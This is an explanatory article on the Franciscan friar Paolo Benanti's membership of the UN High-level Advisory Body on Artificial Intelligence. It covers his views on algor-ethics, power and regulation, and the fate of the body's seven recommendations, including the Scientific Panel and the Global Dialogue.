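# Paolo Benanti on the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence

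## The UN advisory body and Benanti's appointment

On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts, to recommend what rules, standards and institutions the world needs to govern AI. The group worked for about a year and wrote an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and moral theologian whom newspapers often call the Pope's adviser on AI, was the only Italian member. Other members included government ministers, computer scientists and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

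The members wrote as a group and spoke only for themselves, so Benanti's membership alone is little evidence of what he contributed or what the Vatican wanted. Judging either requires knowing what kind of body this was and on what terms he joined it.

### Origin and mandate

Guterres had announced the idea three years earlier, in the United Nations' 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. He wrote that he intended to set up an advisory body on AI cooperation to guide him and the international community on AI that is trustworthy, safe, sustainable and respectful of human rights. He planned a forum where states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups would share good practice and exchange views on standards. The body he launched in 2023 consisted of individuals, and their main job was to write recommendations. Under the 2020 plan, a professor at a pontifical university,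 such as Benanti, could have taken part only as an institution's delegate.

The UN accepted self-nominations through a public call for experts, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, which closed on 31 August 2023. Under the terms of reference, reprinted in an annex to the UN's final report, member states could also nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General chose the members. The UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports over 2,000 nominations, while *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of UN draft slides, reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. The two figures may count different things, since several people can nominate the same expert. On either figure, about one candidate in fifty got a seat.

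In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres asked for preliminary recommendations in three areas by the end of the year:

- the international governance of AI
- a shared understanding of its risks and challenges
- the opportunities for using AI to speed up the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 development aims for 2030

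He wanted the results to inform the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders planned for September 2024, and the negotiations over the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the leaders were to adopt at the summit.

The terms of reference required the members to produce a first report by 31 December 2023, with a high-level analysis of the options, and a second by 31 August 2024, which could extend to the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". They met the first deadline but missed the second by 19 days, publishing the final report on 19 September 2024, three days before heads of state adopted the Compact.

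The body was advisory and could not bind governments, companies or the UN. It relied on member states to take up its proposals. Its terms of reference required it to respect existing UN structures and the prerogatives of states and industry. Donors funded it outside the regular UN budget, and a small secretariat in the office of the UN's technology envoy supported it.

Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI at the time of the launch, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company. Two other members, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the technology policy specialist Marietje Schaake, served as co-rapporteurs. Benanti held none of these four posts. According to the United Nations slides, the members met first online, then in New York on 7 and 8 December 2023, in Geneva in March 2024 and in Singapore in May, and there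 were also more than forty working-group meetings.

### Thirty-eight members or thirty-nine

Accounts of the body's size differ. *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024), a report by the Italian news agency ANSA, gives the number of experts as 38. The UN describes the body as having 39 members from 33 countries, and the list the UN released at the launch, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), contains 39 names.

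The extra name belongs to Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. The terms of reference provide for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", and the RenAIssance Foundation (2023), the organisation behind the Rome Call for AI Ethics, explained the day after the launch that Gill sat on the body as a permanent member from the UN Secretariat. Guterres therefore recruited 38 experts, and the count of 39 includes Gill. He is also the only person on the launch list with no country beside his name. The United Nations had planned for "up to 32 experts" in an earlier notice, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, so Guterres enlarged the group before he announced it.

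The 39 members were 20 women and 19 men. They included the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI; Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. Benanti is the only member listed under a religious title. His entry reads "Third Order Regular Franciscan, Lecturer at the Pontifical Gregorian University, Italy".

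### Benanti's career up to the appointment

Benanti was a year short of an engineering degree at Rome's Sapienza University when he left to join the Franciscans, he told the Associated Press in *The Vatican's top expert on AI ethics is a friar* (2024). He belongs to the order's Third Order Regular branch. In 2012 he earned a doctorate in moral theology from the Gregorian, a Jesuit university in Rome, with a thesis on the cyborg and the human body. He taught there from 2008 to 2025 and has since moved to LUISS University, according to *Paolo Benanti*, a profile by Georgetown University's Berkley Center.

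By October 2023 Benanti had standing in both the Vatican and the Italian state. In the Vatican, he was a member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, a papal bioethics institution, where he was responsible for AI. He was also scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, which describes him as one of the main inspirers of the Rome Call.

The Rome Call is a short statement of six principles for AI. Benanti recounts its history in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025). American technology companies and the Vatican first made contact in 2016 and 2017. In 2019 Pope Francis received a group of technology leaders, one of whom proposed that they do something together, and the text followed in 2020. Its promoters named it after Rome and avoided the word "Vatican" because they wanted something non-denominational that almost anyone could accept. They held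 the ceremony on Italian soil, on the avenue that leads to St Peter's. The Catholic Church signed first, and Microsoft and IBM were among the other early signatories. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in 2023, and leaders of other religions signed in Hiroshima in July 2024.

The Call is not binding. Benanti told Heuer (2025), in *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, that it "isn't a normative framework" and that its promoters do not give anyone a stamp of approval. Still, by the time Guterres chose him, he had helped get a church and several competing companies to sign one page of principles, and the UN faced a similar problem of getting different parties to agree, on a larger scale.

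His work for the Italian government started earlier. The local news site Anagnia reports that in 2018 the economic development ministry appointed him to a group of thirty experts to draft a national AI strategy. Pisa (2023), who interviewed him for *La Repubblica* during the New York meeting, mentions that he also belonged to a newer government committee on AI strategy. He was also a member of a commission on AI and information attached to the Prime Minister's office, and became its chair on 5 January 2024. ANSA reported that he replaced former prime minister Giuliano Amato, who had announced his resignation earlier that day.

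This commission was also advisory. Benanti described its work to the parliamentary committee that oversees public broadcasting (transcript in Commissione parlamentare vigilanza RAI, *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024). He said the commission was studying how AI affects journalism and publishing, and that its report would aim only to show politicians the situation and their options.

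### Whom he represented

Neither the UN nor Benanti's own institutions named his nominator in what they published about the appointment, including the launch list, his UN biography, and the announcements by the Gregorian and the RenAIssance Foundation. Italy, a university, a colleague or Benanti himself could have put him forward, because the public call was open to all of them.

Italian institutions embraced him quickly once he had the seat. Within weeks, the Permanent Mission of Italy to the United Nations held a discussion with him and Gill, according to its *Round Table Hosted by Italy*. There he called for a universal language that could turn ethical directives into instructions for machines, the core of what he calls algor-ethics. The Italian Senate's human rights commission also scheduled a hearing with him as a member of the UN body for 29 November, according to its agenda, the Senato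 della Repubblica's *Ordine del giorno* (2023). These invitations are evidence of Italian interest in an Italian member, but they are weak evidence about the nomination, since a government would probably have welcomed its only national on the body however he got there.

Benanti served as an individual and did not formally represent Italy or the Church. Guterres said at the launch that the members would "serve in their personal capacity", and the United Nations final report repeats that they took part as individuals, adding that its wording does not imply endorsement by their organisations. Benanti's participation therefore did not imply endorsement by the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which has observer status at the UN and its own diplomats there, just as a Microsoft or Google employee's participation did not imply endorsement by the company. His biography on the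 United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page covers his order, his degrees, his research and his work for Italy's digital agency, but lists no Vatican post.

The final report describes itself as a "majority consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. Benanti may therefore have argued for, accepted or disliked any given sentence in it.

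Descriptions of how close Benanti was to the Pope vary. The Associated Press wrote in January 2024 that he "has the ear of Pope Francis", and quoted him as saying that he helped to clarify technical terms for the Pope when they met. In his interview with Heuer, however, he called the idea that he advised the Pope "a misunderstanding by the media". He said he was "only a consultant", someone, usually a professor, whom the Pope appoints to help with particular topics and who writes documents when the Holy See has a specific question. Both accounts can be true, because a consultant may well explain machine learning to a pope without having the authority to speak for him, and it is that authority that would have mattered at the UN.

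### How he described the appointment and the task

The personal-capacity rule did not require Benanti to set aside his background, and he drew on it heavily in his first public comments. In *UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the Pontifical Gregorian University's notice of his appointment, he pointed out that the university calls itself a "University of Nations". He hoped to learn how its universality and its *cura personalis*, the Jesuit ideal of care for each whole person, could help different peoples to develop and live together in peace.

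La Civiltà Cattolica, a Jesuit journal in Rome, asked Benanti whether the choice of a friar as the group's only Italian meant that the Italian Church was ahead of the rest of the country in thinking about AI. He answered that AI had caught most people by surprise and was a great challenge for everyone. But he said the Church and the Franciscans had long experience of other great social and cultural transitions, and that belonging to them helped him see what was continuous in the present change and what was new. He thought the moment might also open new conversations between the Church and the rest of the world.

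Benanti gave his fullest account of the committee's work on 12 December 2023, a few days after the New York meeting, in an interview with Vatican media, *L'Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune* (2023). He began by noting that the committee, as its title indicates, only advises the Secretary-General. He said Guterres had asked the members first to form a balanced picture of what was happening, including the great benefits AI could bring, such as better medical care and new forms of wealth. They were also to assess the risks and offer a possible framework within which states could seek international agreements based on shared values.

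This closely matches the three areas in Guterres's launch remarks, though in a different order, so most of it faithfully reports the mandate. The emphasis is more Benanti's own. He named growing inequality among the risks, but he spent longest on the ability of systems like ChatGPT to tell stories. He argued that stories shape public opinion, and that someone could use such a system to stir up social hatred or create enemies where none exist. He therefore thought that bodies working for peace and fair development should watch these systems very carefully.

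Benanti said the purpose of the framework was for agreements on values to help AI become a form of development and not merely a way for a few to make money. Earlier in the interview, he had drawn the same distinction from Catholic social teaching. On this view, innovation is the ability to do something more efficiently or more powerfully, so an atomic bomb is an innovation on a pistol, though not morally better. Development directs innovation towards the common good.

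Benanti discussed the Church's contribution only when the interviewer asked, as a separate topic from the UN's task. He said the Church understands itself as "expert in humanity" and is present everywhere, so it can gather people's hopes and fears and offer them to the wider debate. He named two perspectives it could bring, fraternity and care for the planet as a common home, both themes of Pope Francis.

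## What Benanti says about governing AI worldwide

Benanti has given many interviews about AI since he joined the advisory body, mostly to newspapers and magazines. His answers are short, and he sometimes defines the same word in different ways, but together they make an argument. He starts from the claim that every new tool changes who has power over whom, and concludes that citizens should decide how much power to give to algorithms.

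### Power and algor-ethics

Benanti told the French Catholic newspaper *La Croix* that no technology is neutral, because every technological object "generates a shift in power" (translated; Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol, 2024). A century ago, he said, the car led to public spaces made for it, whether or not any given person wanted to drive.

He also mentioned the bridges of Robert Moses, the official who planned much of twentieth-century New York. According to a well-known story, Moses built the bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches too low for buses, so people without cars, many of them poor and Black, had trouble getting there. Historians disagree about whether he intended this, but Benanti's example holds either way, because a low bridge keeps buses out.

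Benanti compared the bridges with the algorithm that booked Covid-19 vaccinations in Italy. He did not say who had lost power to it. Presumably he meant that software now determined who got which appointment, a decision that a doctor or clerk would otherwise have made and might have had to justify.

Benanti calls the study of such shifts algor-ethics. He told *La Croix* that he was the first to use the word, in 2018, and defined it as the ethics of technology applied to algorithms, which looks at how they shape and transfer power within society. He does not conclude that technology is bad. He said a virtual assistant on a phone could be a teenager's worst enemy if it encouraged bad choices, but could save the life of an old person who used it to call for help after an accident.

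Elsewhere he has explained algor-ethics differently. In an interview with Santolini (2024) for the Italian daily *La Stampa*, he contrasted it with "algocracy", a form of power that works through algorithms and that citizens cannot question. An algorithm that grants one person a loan and refuses another distributes resources, he said, and people have done that in many unjust ways in the past. Algor-ethics would let citizens open the "black box", see what kinds of power they might hand to algorithms, and debate this democratically. Heuer gives a more technical version, close to what Benanti said at the Italian mission's round table, in which people "transform moral value into something calculable" for a machine. Pope Francis, speaking to the G7 leaders in June 2024, used the word for a set of principles that different cultures could share.

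These accounts can be combined. Citizens could examine what an algorithm does, agree on what it should do, and have engineers write the agreement into software. The last step looks the hardest. Benanti says that only humans can perceive ethical value, while machines work with numbers. Somebody would have to turn a word like "dignity" into something a computer can calculate, and that person would gain the sort of hidden power that Benanti wants to expose.

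### Ends, means and guardrails

Benanti thinks AI needs closer control than a bridge or a car because it can work out for itself how to reach a goal. In his December 2023 interview with Vatican media, he used the English word "agency" for this and explained it as the capacity to adapt to a context to pursue an end. He said that the end does not justify the means, so a machine that can determine which means best serve its end needs very wide "ethical guardrails".

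Benanti illustrated the difference between ends and means with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner tells it to clean the house, and the robot handles only the means, by running the suction, turning back when it bumps into things, and coping with the stairs. He said that humans must keep choosing the ends, and that only they can, because a machine has no consciousness with which to question itself or the world. He also warned that people who give machines goals without thinking hard about them can cause a catastrophe, even if no machine is conscious.

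Guardrails limit the harm a machine does while pursuing its goal, but they do not make the goal a good one. To address the goal itself, Benanti relies on his distinction between mere innovation and development, which serves the common good.

Benanti likes to compare AI guardrails to seat belts and the rules of the road, which prevent accidents without holding back the car. He told Heuer that people who develop a car start by drafting the rules for driving in public. But cars had been on the roads for more than half a century before governments began to require seat belts, so car safety rules developed more slowly and messily than he described.

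In early 2025 he gave another reason for human control, in an interview that Periódico Avenida (2025) reprinted from the Spanish Catholic weekly *Alfa y Omega*. He said that people could once choose whether to use a technology, but that technology has become infrastructure, which can hide who is responsible for what. He gave the example of medicine, where a series of technical systems can replace the direct relationship between doctor and patient. This is a practical problem for his own scheme, because requiring humans to choose the ends is of little use if nobody can find out who chose them.

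### Who gains and who pays

Benanti calls AI a multiplier because it can increase existing wealth and resources but also worsen shortages. He attributes this partly to ownership. He told Vatican media that nine global companies, each with a market value above a trillion dollars, were making the major innovations in AI. For comparison, he put Britain's annual output at 3.3 trillion. He did not name the nine companies. He worries that everyone else will come to depend on a few monopolists, a concern that would still apply if there were fewer than nine.

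By September 2026 he was using the mobile phone to illustrate that dependence. In *KI-Berater des Papstes*, the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress reports on his interview with the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*. It quotes him as saying that people pay 1,000 to 1,500 euros for a phone and own the hardware, but only license the software. The company that owns the software can therefore make them use the phone as it wants. "We are all part of the game", he said, but we do not decide the rules (translated).

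Benanti also sees inequality in how AI is trained. Companies improve systems like ChatGPT by having people compare answers and mark the better ones, and he says these people live in very poor parts of the world. He told the Associated Press in January 2024 that the West's best AI tools were "trained with underpaid workers from English-speaking former colonies". He did not want people to remember this period as "the season in which we extract from the global South cognitive resources".

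Benanti also worries about physical resources. AI runs on computers that need rare earths and other materials with a very high environmental impact, and it consumes a great deal of electricity. He told Vatican media that the world's poorest nations might end up bearing the burden. He was more relaxed six months later, when *La Croix* asked whether AI was ecologically sustainable. He replied that streaming a film uses less energy than going to an air-conditioned cinema and eating popcorn. That may be true, but it only compares two ways of watching a film and leaves out the mines and data centres he had talked about before.

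Benanti also sees colonialism in the way companies sell finished products. Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, had connected an Indigenous people deep in the Amazon, with effects that Santolini called devastating. She asked Benanti whether this was digital neocolonialism, and he answered, "Absolutely" (translated). He blamed the belief that a technology must be good for everyone simply because it exists. He also blamed the business model, saying that Musk made more money the more these people used the internet and so pushed them to use it as much as possible.

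Pope Leo XIV has used similar language. According to *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026), he warned Catholic legislators in August 2026 that AI risked becoming a tool of "economic colonialism". Popes were criticising economic colonialism long before they discussed AI, so this does not show that the phrase came from Benanti.

Benanti has sounded more worried about jobs in some interviews than in others. In early November 2023 he told Panettiere (2023), of the Italian newspaper *Quotidiano Nazionale*, that higher productivity would not necessarily reduce employment, and that people should avoid "catastrophism" (translated). On 12 December he told Vatican media that AI would hit white-collar work very hard. Early industrial machines replaced muscle, he said, and AI replaces some mental work, so it threatens the jobs that make up the middle class. He warned that without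 rules based on social justice, the effects on the cohesion of democratic states could be devastating. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because he made the second conditional on bad management.

### What he wants from regulation

Benanti has spoken more about the aims of regulation than about its details. At a British summit in early November 2023, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for international cooperation on the risks of the most advanced AI. Benanti told Panettiere that it was an important first step. He said everyone now understood that such a powerful tool needed rules, but people did not yet know exactly how to regulate it.

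His one specific proposal was for laws to protect "neurorights", meaning rights that shield a person's mind from technological interference, starting with the right not to be manipulated by a machine. He said AI's convincing text and images could sway public opinion and persuade people to harm themselves or others. He told Pisa a month later that a machine might manipulate people just below the level of their awareness. He recalled Cambridge Analytica, which had improperly obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and asked what someone could do with today's far more powerful tools. He did not explain how a court would distinguish manipulation from ordinary advertising, which also tries to influence people without their noticing, though such a law would depend on that distinction.

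The interview with Pisa took place as negotiators in Brussels were reaching a deal on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Benanti defended the law firmly. When Pisa raised the objection that strict rules might leave Europe less competitive than the United States, Benanti replied that Europeans could not let something into their market without first assessing the risks, even if some technology arrived late as a result.

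He most liked that the law lets citizens lodge complaints, for example about how someone handles their biometric data. He also welcomed its limits on facial recognition. Hotel guests have to show an identity document, he said, but they present it themselves. If every camera can identify passers-by, he said, it is no longer clear who owns their identity.

In his interview with Heuer, Benanti seems to give the opposite advice, warning against making rules too fast. The interview came out in February 2025 but took place earlier, since it gives Pope Francis's age as 86 and he was 88 by then. It is therefore poor evidence that Benanti changed his mind after the AI Act. He objected to hasty drafting. His model was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took years to write. Lawmakers used the time to protect any data that someone could link to a person, instead of a fixed list, so the law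 also covers the new links that AI can now make. He thought the AI Act was going in the same direction. He accepts that products may be delayed, and he would rather wait longer for a law than have a bad one.

In the *Welt am Sonntag* interview, Benanti warned of a shift of power that was completely overwhelming democratic institutions. He said the problem is "how we regulate" technology (translated), although Kathpress ran the story under a line saying that he saw the greatest danger in regulation. He had told the Associated Press in 2024 that regulating AI should not mean limiting its development, but keeping it compatible with democracy, which he called a "fragile system". Because technology moves fast, he proposes treating rules as temporary and continually adjusting them. This is sensible, but it puts the greatest burden on legislatures that, by his own account, are already failing to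 keep up.

### AGI and human control

Pisa also asked Benanti in December 2023 whether he believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that might one day surpass humans. He called it a subject for fortune-tellers (translated) and noted that experts disagreed, with some expecting it within ten years. He then raised the more practical question of how much room a future AI could have to act outside human control. If people answered that now, he said, they would know how to use the technology for everyone's good.

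Benanti's joke about AGI is less apt now. By late 2026, AI agents could carry out long tasks with little supervision and outperform leading experts in parts of mathematics, so forecasts of AGI had far more evidence behind them than in 2023. But people who build and use these agents now face his question about control every day.

He has not given a detailed answer in the interviews he has published since. When Heuer asked whether AI systems might be conscious, he called this hypothetical and said it was much more urgent to discuss their effects on work, equality, energy and water. When Heuer asked about a "super AI", he answered in religious terms, saying that people who treat a machine as an oracle are making an idol of it because nobody has taught them what it is. Neither reply deals with the danger he had described to Vatican media, that a machine that is not conscious could do great damage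 in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

*Alfa y Omega* asked him more directly, in 2025, whether there was still time to stop AI from getting out of hand. He answered that it is always possible to convert technology, citing the prophet Isaiah's image of people turning swords into ploughs. He said the task is never finished and nobody should give it up for lost. The image conveys hope, but it fits AI imperfectly, because a sword stays where its owner puts it and Benanti argued for guardrails on the grounds that AI does not.

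Benanti has told interviewers since November 2023 that "natural stupidity" worries him more than artificial intelligence. In 2023 he meant mainly short-sighted or selfish use of AI. When he repeated the line to *Welt am Sonntag* in September 2026, he added that he feared the people who control AI. Pope Leo spoke about the machines themselves a few days later. Kathpress' *Papst wegen KI "nicht in Panik"* reports that the Pope was not panicking, but wanted to ensure AI never reached a point where it could destroy humanity. The two views may be compatible, since the people who control AI might let that happen, but Benanti's public remarks put much less weight on that risk.

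### Company pledges and enforcement

Although Benanti fears the people who control AI, he has spent years collecting their signatures. *La Croix* asked him about "ethics washing", in which companies talk about ethics to reassure the public while they keep deploying the same systems. He answered that ethics would not solve every problem but could do some good. He said that companies that follow the principles early will find it cheaper to comply with the law later, and that many employees want their work to do some good. In his experience, many companies seek an honest dialogue, though he admitted this was no guarantee. He insisted that companies must not be allowed to take over the question of ethics.

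These are good reasons for a company to sign a pledge, but the charge was that companies sign and then change nothing. To answer it, he needed examples of products that companies had altered or withdrawn because of their promises, and he gave none. His point about cost also assumes that a law will follow, since early compliance saves nothing otherwise. When *Alfa y Omega* suggested that nobody was doing anything concrete about AI's dangers, he pointed to the Rome Call and its signatories. Signatures are evidence of agreement, but they don't show that a company has changed anything, since the Call's promoters certify no one.

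Benanti acknowledges that binding rules have a similar problem at the global level. "Enforceability is the real problem", he told Heuer, because no global police force can step in. Even if people drafted ideal rules for the whole world, he said, countries would still have their autonomy, and markets and money would still have power. When Heuer asked whether AI needed something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, Benanti doubted that the treaty was really working but said that something was better than nothing.

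That power can also work in favour of regulation. Benanti expected Microsoft to obey the AI Act because Europe is an important market for it, and the same is probably true of other large firms. A small, poor country cannot pressure a company in this way, because the company loses little by leaving. Yet in his account, such countries supply the cheap labour and may suffer the environmental damage. A treaty could help them if richer states agreed to enforce it, but Benanti has not said how to persuade those states.

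## What the two reports proposed and what the UN did with them

The advisory body faced the enforcement problem that Benanti described to Heuer. In December 2023 its members said that a global system for governing AI should include monitoring and enforcement. Nine months later they made seven recommendations, none of which would give anyone the power to punish a state or a company. UN member states have since acted on two of them by creating a scientific panel and a global policy meeting. Progress on the others has been slower.

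### Principles and functions

The members had about two months to write their first report, and they did not try to design institutions in it. In the UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report* (2023), they called their method "form follows function": they would first settle what global governance should achieve and only later ask which organisations should do it. They set out five guiding principles:

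- Everyone should share in the benefits of AI and in governing it.
- Governments should govern AI in the public interest.
- Rules for AI should develop alongside rules for data, and countries should build up "data commons", collections of data for public use.
- Governance should be universal, and should link existing institutions with companies, academics and civil society.
- It should follow the UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

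The second principle requires the most of governments. The members wrote that self-regulation by companies was not enough and that states had to enforce binding norms consistently, so that public interests prevail over private ones.

The members then listed seven functions in order of "hardness", roughly how much authority an institution would need to carry them out. The softest was regularly assessing where AI was heading, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Next came making different countries' rules compatible, harmonising safety standards, helping people develop and use AI across borders, and pooling talent, data and computing power. The sixth was monitoring risks and responding to emergencies, and the hardest was holding states and companies to agreed norms.

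They also estimated that scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months to set up, while enforcement, emergency response and verification would take more than 36 months. On this timetable, global enforcement would not be in place before the end of 2026.

### The consultations of 2024

The members discussed these ideas with governments, companies and outside experts in the first half of 2024. The final report lists 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts, on subjects from agriculture to armed conflict, although an annex lists 19. The members also received more than 250 written submissions and held over 40 meetings with governments, UN agencies and others. The UN library's summary of the report instead gives totals of more than 50 consultation sessions and more than 2,000 participants.

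The body also commissioned a survey, which in May 2024 asked 348 AI experts from 68 countries about harms over the next 18 months, to late 2025. Of the experts, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to reliable information, such as through disinformation, 75 per cent about states' use of AI in armed conflict, and 74 per cent about inequality arising from control over AI. Fewer than half were this concerned about AI systems acting in ways that nobody intended. The organisers drew the invitation list from their own and the members' networks, so the survey is better evidence of what the body's wider circle thought than of expert opinion in general.

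The five principles did not change after the consultations, and the fifth, on human rights and international law, received the most support. Many respondents wanted more on data, and the members added a recommendation about it. Respondents disagreed about enforcement. Some asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Others objected that states would first have to agree on treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for policing AI as a technology. The members sided with the second group. The interim report said that a global regime "should carry out" monitoring and enforcement, but the final report mentions these functions only in a closing discussion of what the world might need one day.

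### Three gaps

The final report's case for UN action starts from three gaps in existing AI governance. The first is representation. The members took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries had joined each one:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and those of the G20, both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
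- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

Seven countries had joined all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, and nearly all of these were in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

| UN regional group | Countries in the group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
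|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The choice of initiatives explains part of this result. The seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7, and the sample includes a G7 statement, so other countries had little chance of matching them. The sample also leaves out UN texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which many of the 118 countries had helped to adopt. The figure of 118 is still striking, because joining a single initiative would have taken a country off that list, and some initiatives, including the OECD principles, were open to non-members.

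The second gap is coordination. Different groups of countries may write incompatible rules, and the UN has a similar problem internally. The members found 27 UN-related agreements and other texts that were not written with AI in mind but might apply to it, 23 of them binding. They found another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding.

The third gap, implementation, is between what governments and companies promise and what they do. The members blamed weak accountability and a lack of money. They knew of no fund large enough to help poorer countries use AI, and estimated that one would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services.

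### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The first recommendation was an independent scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts who, like the advisory body's members, would serve in their personal capacity. They would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, shorter quarterly studies, and extra reports when new dangers appeared. The second was a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments would discuss the panel's findings, compare their rules and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.

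Both ideas went into the Global Digital Compact. All 193 member states adopted it in September 2024, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution, 79/325. It adopted the resolution by consensus, according to *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), the annual report of the Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN fund that supported the process. More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 seats.

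The Panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute founded by Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, the co-chairs see the report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. The report's main warning, according to the Canadian research institute IISD, was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. "We can no longer say we did not know", Guterres said at the launch (UN News, 2026). In December 2023 the advisory body's members thought the UN could set up scientific assessment within a year, but the Panel took about 20 months to create and published its first findings almost a year later.

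The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. Only 75 countries had joined any of the seven initiatives, so on either count many governments that had joined none must have attended. The Dialogue therefore did something practical about the representation gap.

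The Dialogue did less to produce agreement. Its main written result was a non-binding 18-page summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published at New York University, explains that the Dialogue gets its legitimacy from including everyone, but that this also makes it hard to move beyond the lowest common denominator. The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, so the Dialogue meets about once a year instead of twice a year as the advisory body wanted.

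Benanti is not known to have a seat on the Panel. Serving on the advisory body did not entitle him to one, because the UN held a new round of applications. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other organisations, and does not have individual members as the advisory body did.

### The other five recommendations

The third recommendation was an AI standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps. By the members' count, the main international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, but had not agreed on definitions of basic words such as "fairness" and "safety". The General Assembly did not include the exchange in its August 2025 resolution, which leaves the work with existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology. According to Stokel-Walker,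 ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin argued in September 2026 that standards could turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements.

The fourth was a capacity development network that would link training centres in different countries and give researchers and officials access to trainers, data and computing power. Member states have started work on a similar network. In a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres thanked them for responding to his call to form a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building.

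The fifth was a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". It would pay for computing power, data and testing tools in countries that could not otherwise get them. The members said the fund could not guarantee access to the most advanced computers, which even rich countries struggled to obtain.

The fund has advanced mostly through reports and proposals. In the Compact, member states asked Guterres for voluntary financing options that took the advisory body's proposal into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. In July 2025 he responded with a report on how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In New Delhi he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual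 revenue. When he launched the Panel's report in July 2026, he was still promising to set out capacity-building proposals "soon", according to his remarks (United Nations, 2026).

Raising $3 billion will be hard. The Digital Cooperation Fund, which is separate and covers several kinds of digital work, had only $8.6 million in commitments by March 2026. In its statement at the Geneva Dialogue, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on what governments had already promised.

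The sixth recommendation was a global framework for AI training data. The members suggested that a UN agency such as the Commission on International Trade Law could start the process. The framework would set common standards for where training data comes from and how developers use it. It would also encourage data trusts, in which people let trustees decide who may use their data and on what terms. The August 2025 resolution did not create this framework either. Guterres has since given a speech, published by the United Nations, that organises his AI plans around policy, science and capacity. In it he treats data as one of several things that poorer countries lack. The advisory body's concern was broader, because it also covered who controls data and who profits from it.

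The seventh was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. The members wanted it to serve the panel, the dialogue and the other new bodies, because they thought one office would cost less than separate support from different organisations. Instead, Guterres's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies jointly run the Dialogue's secretariat, according to a United Nations (2026) notice, and the Panel has separate support arrangements. The digital technologies office does some of the work the members proposed for the AI office, but it covers much more than AI.

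### The dispute over an international agency

The biggest argument about the final report is over the members' decision not to propose, for the time being, a global AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Guterres had been open to such an agency, and the terms of reference had left room for one.

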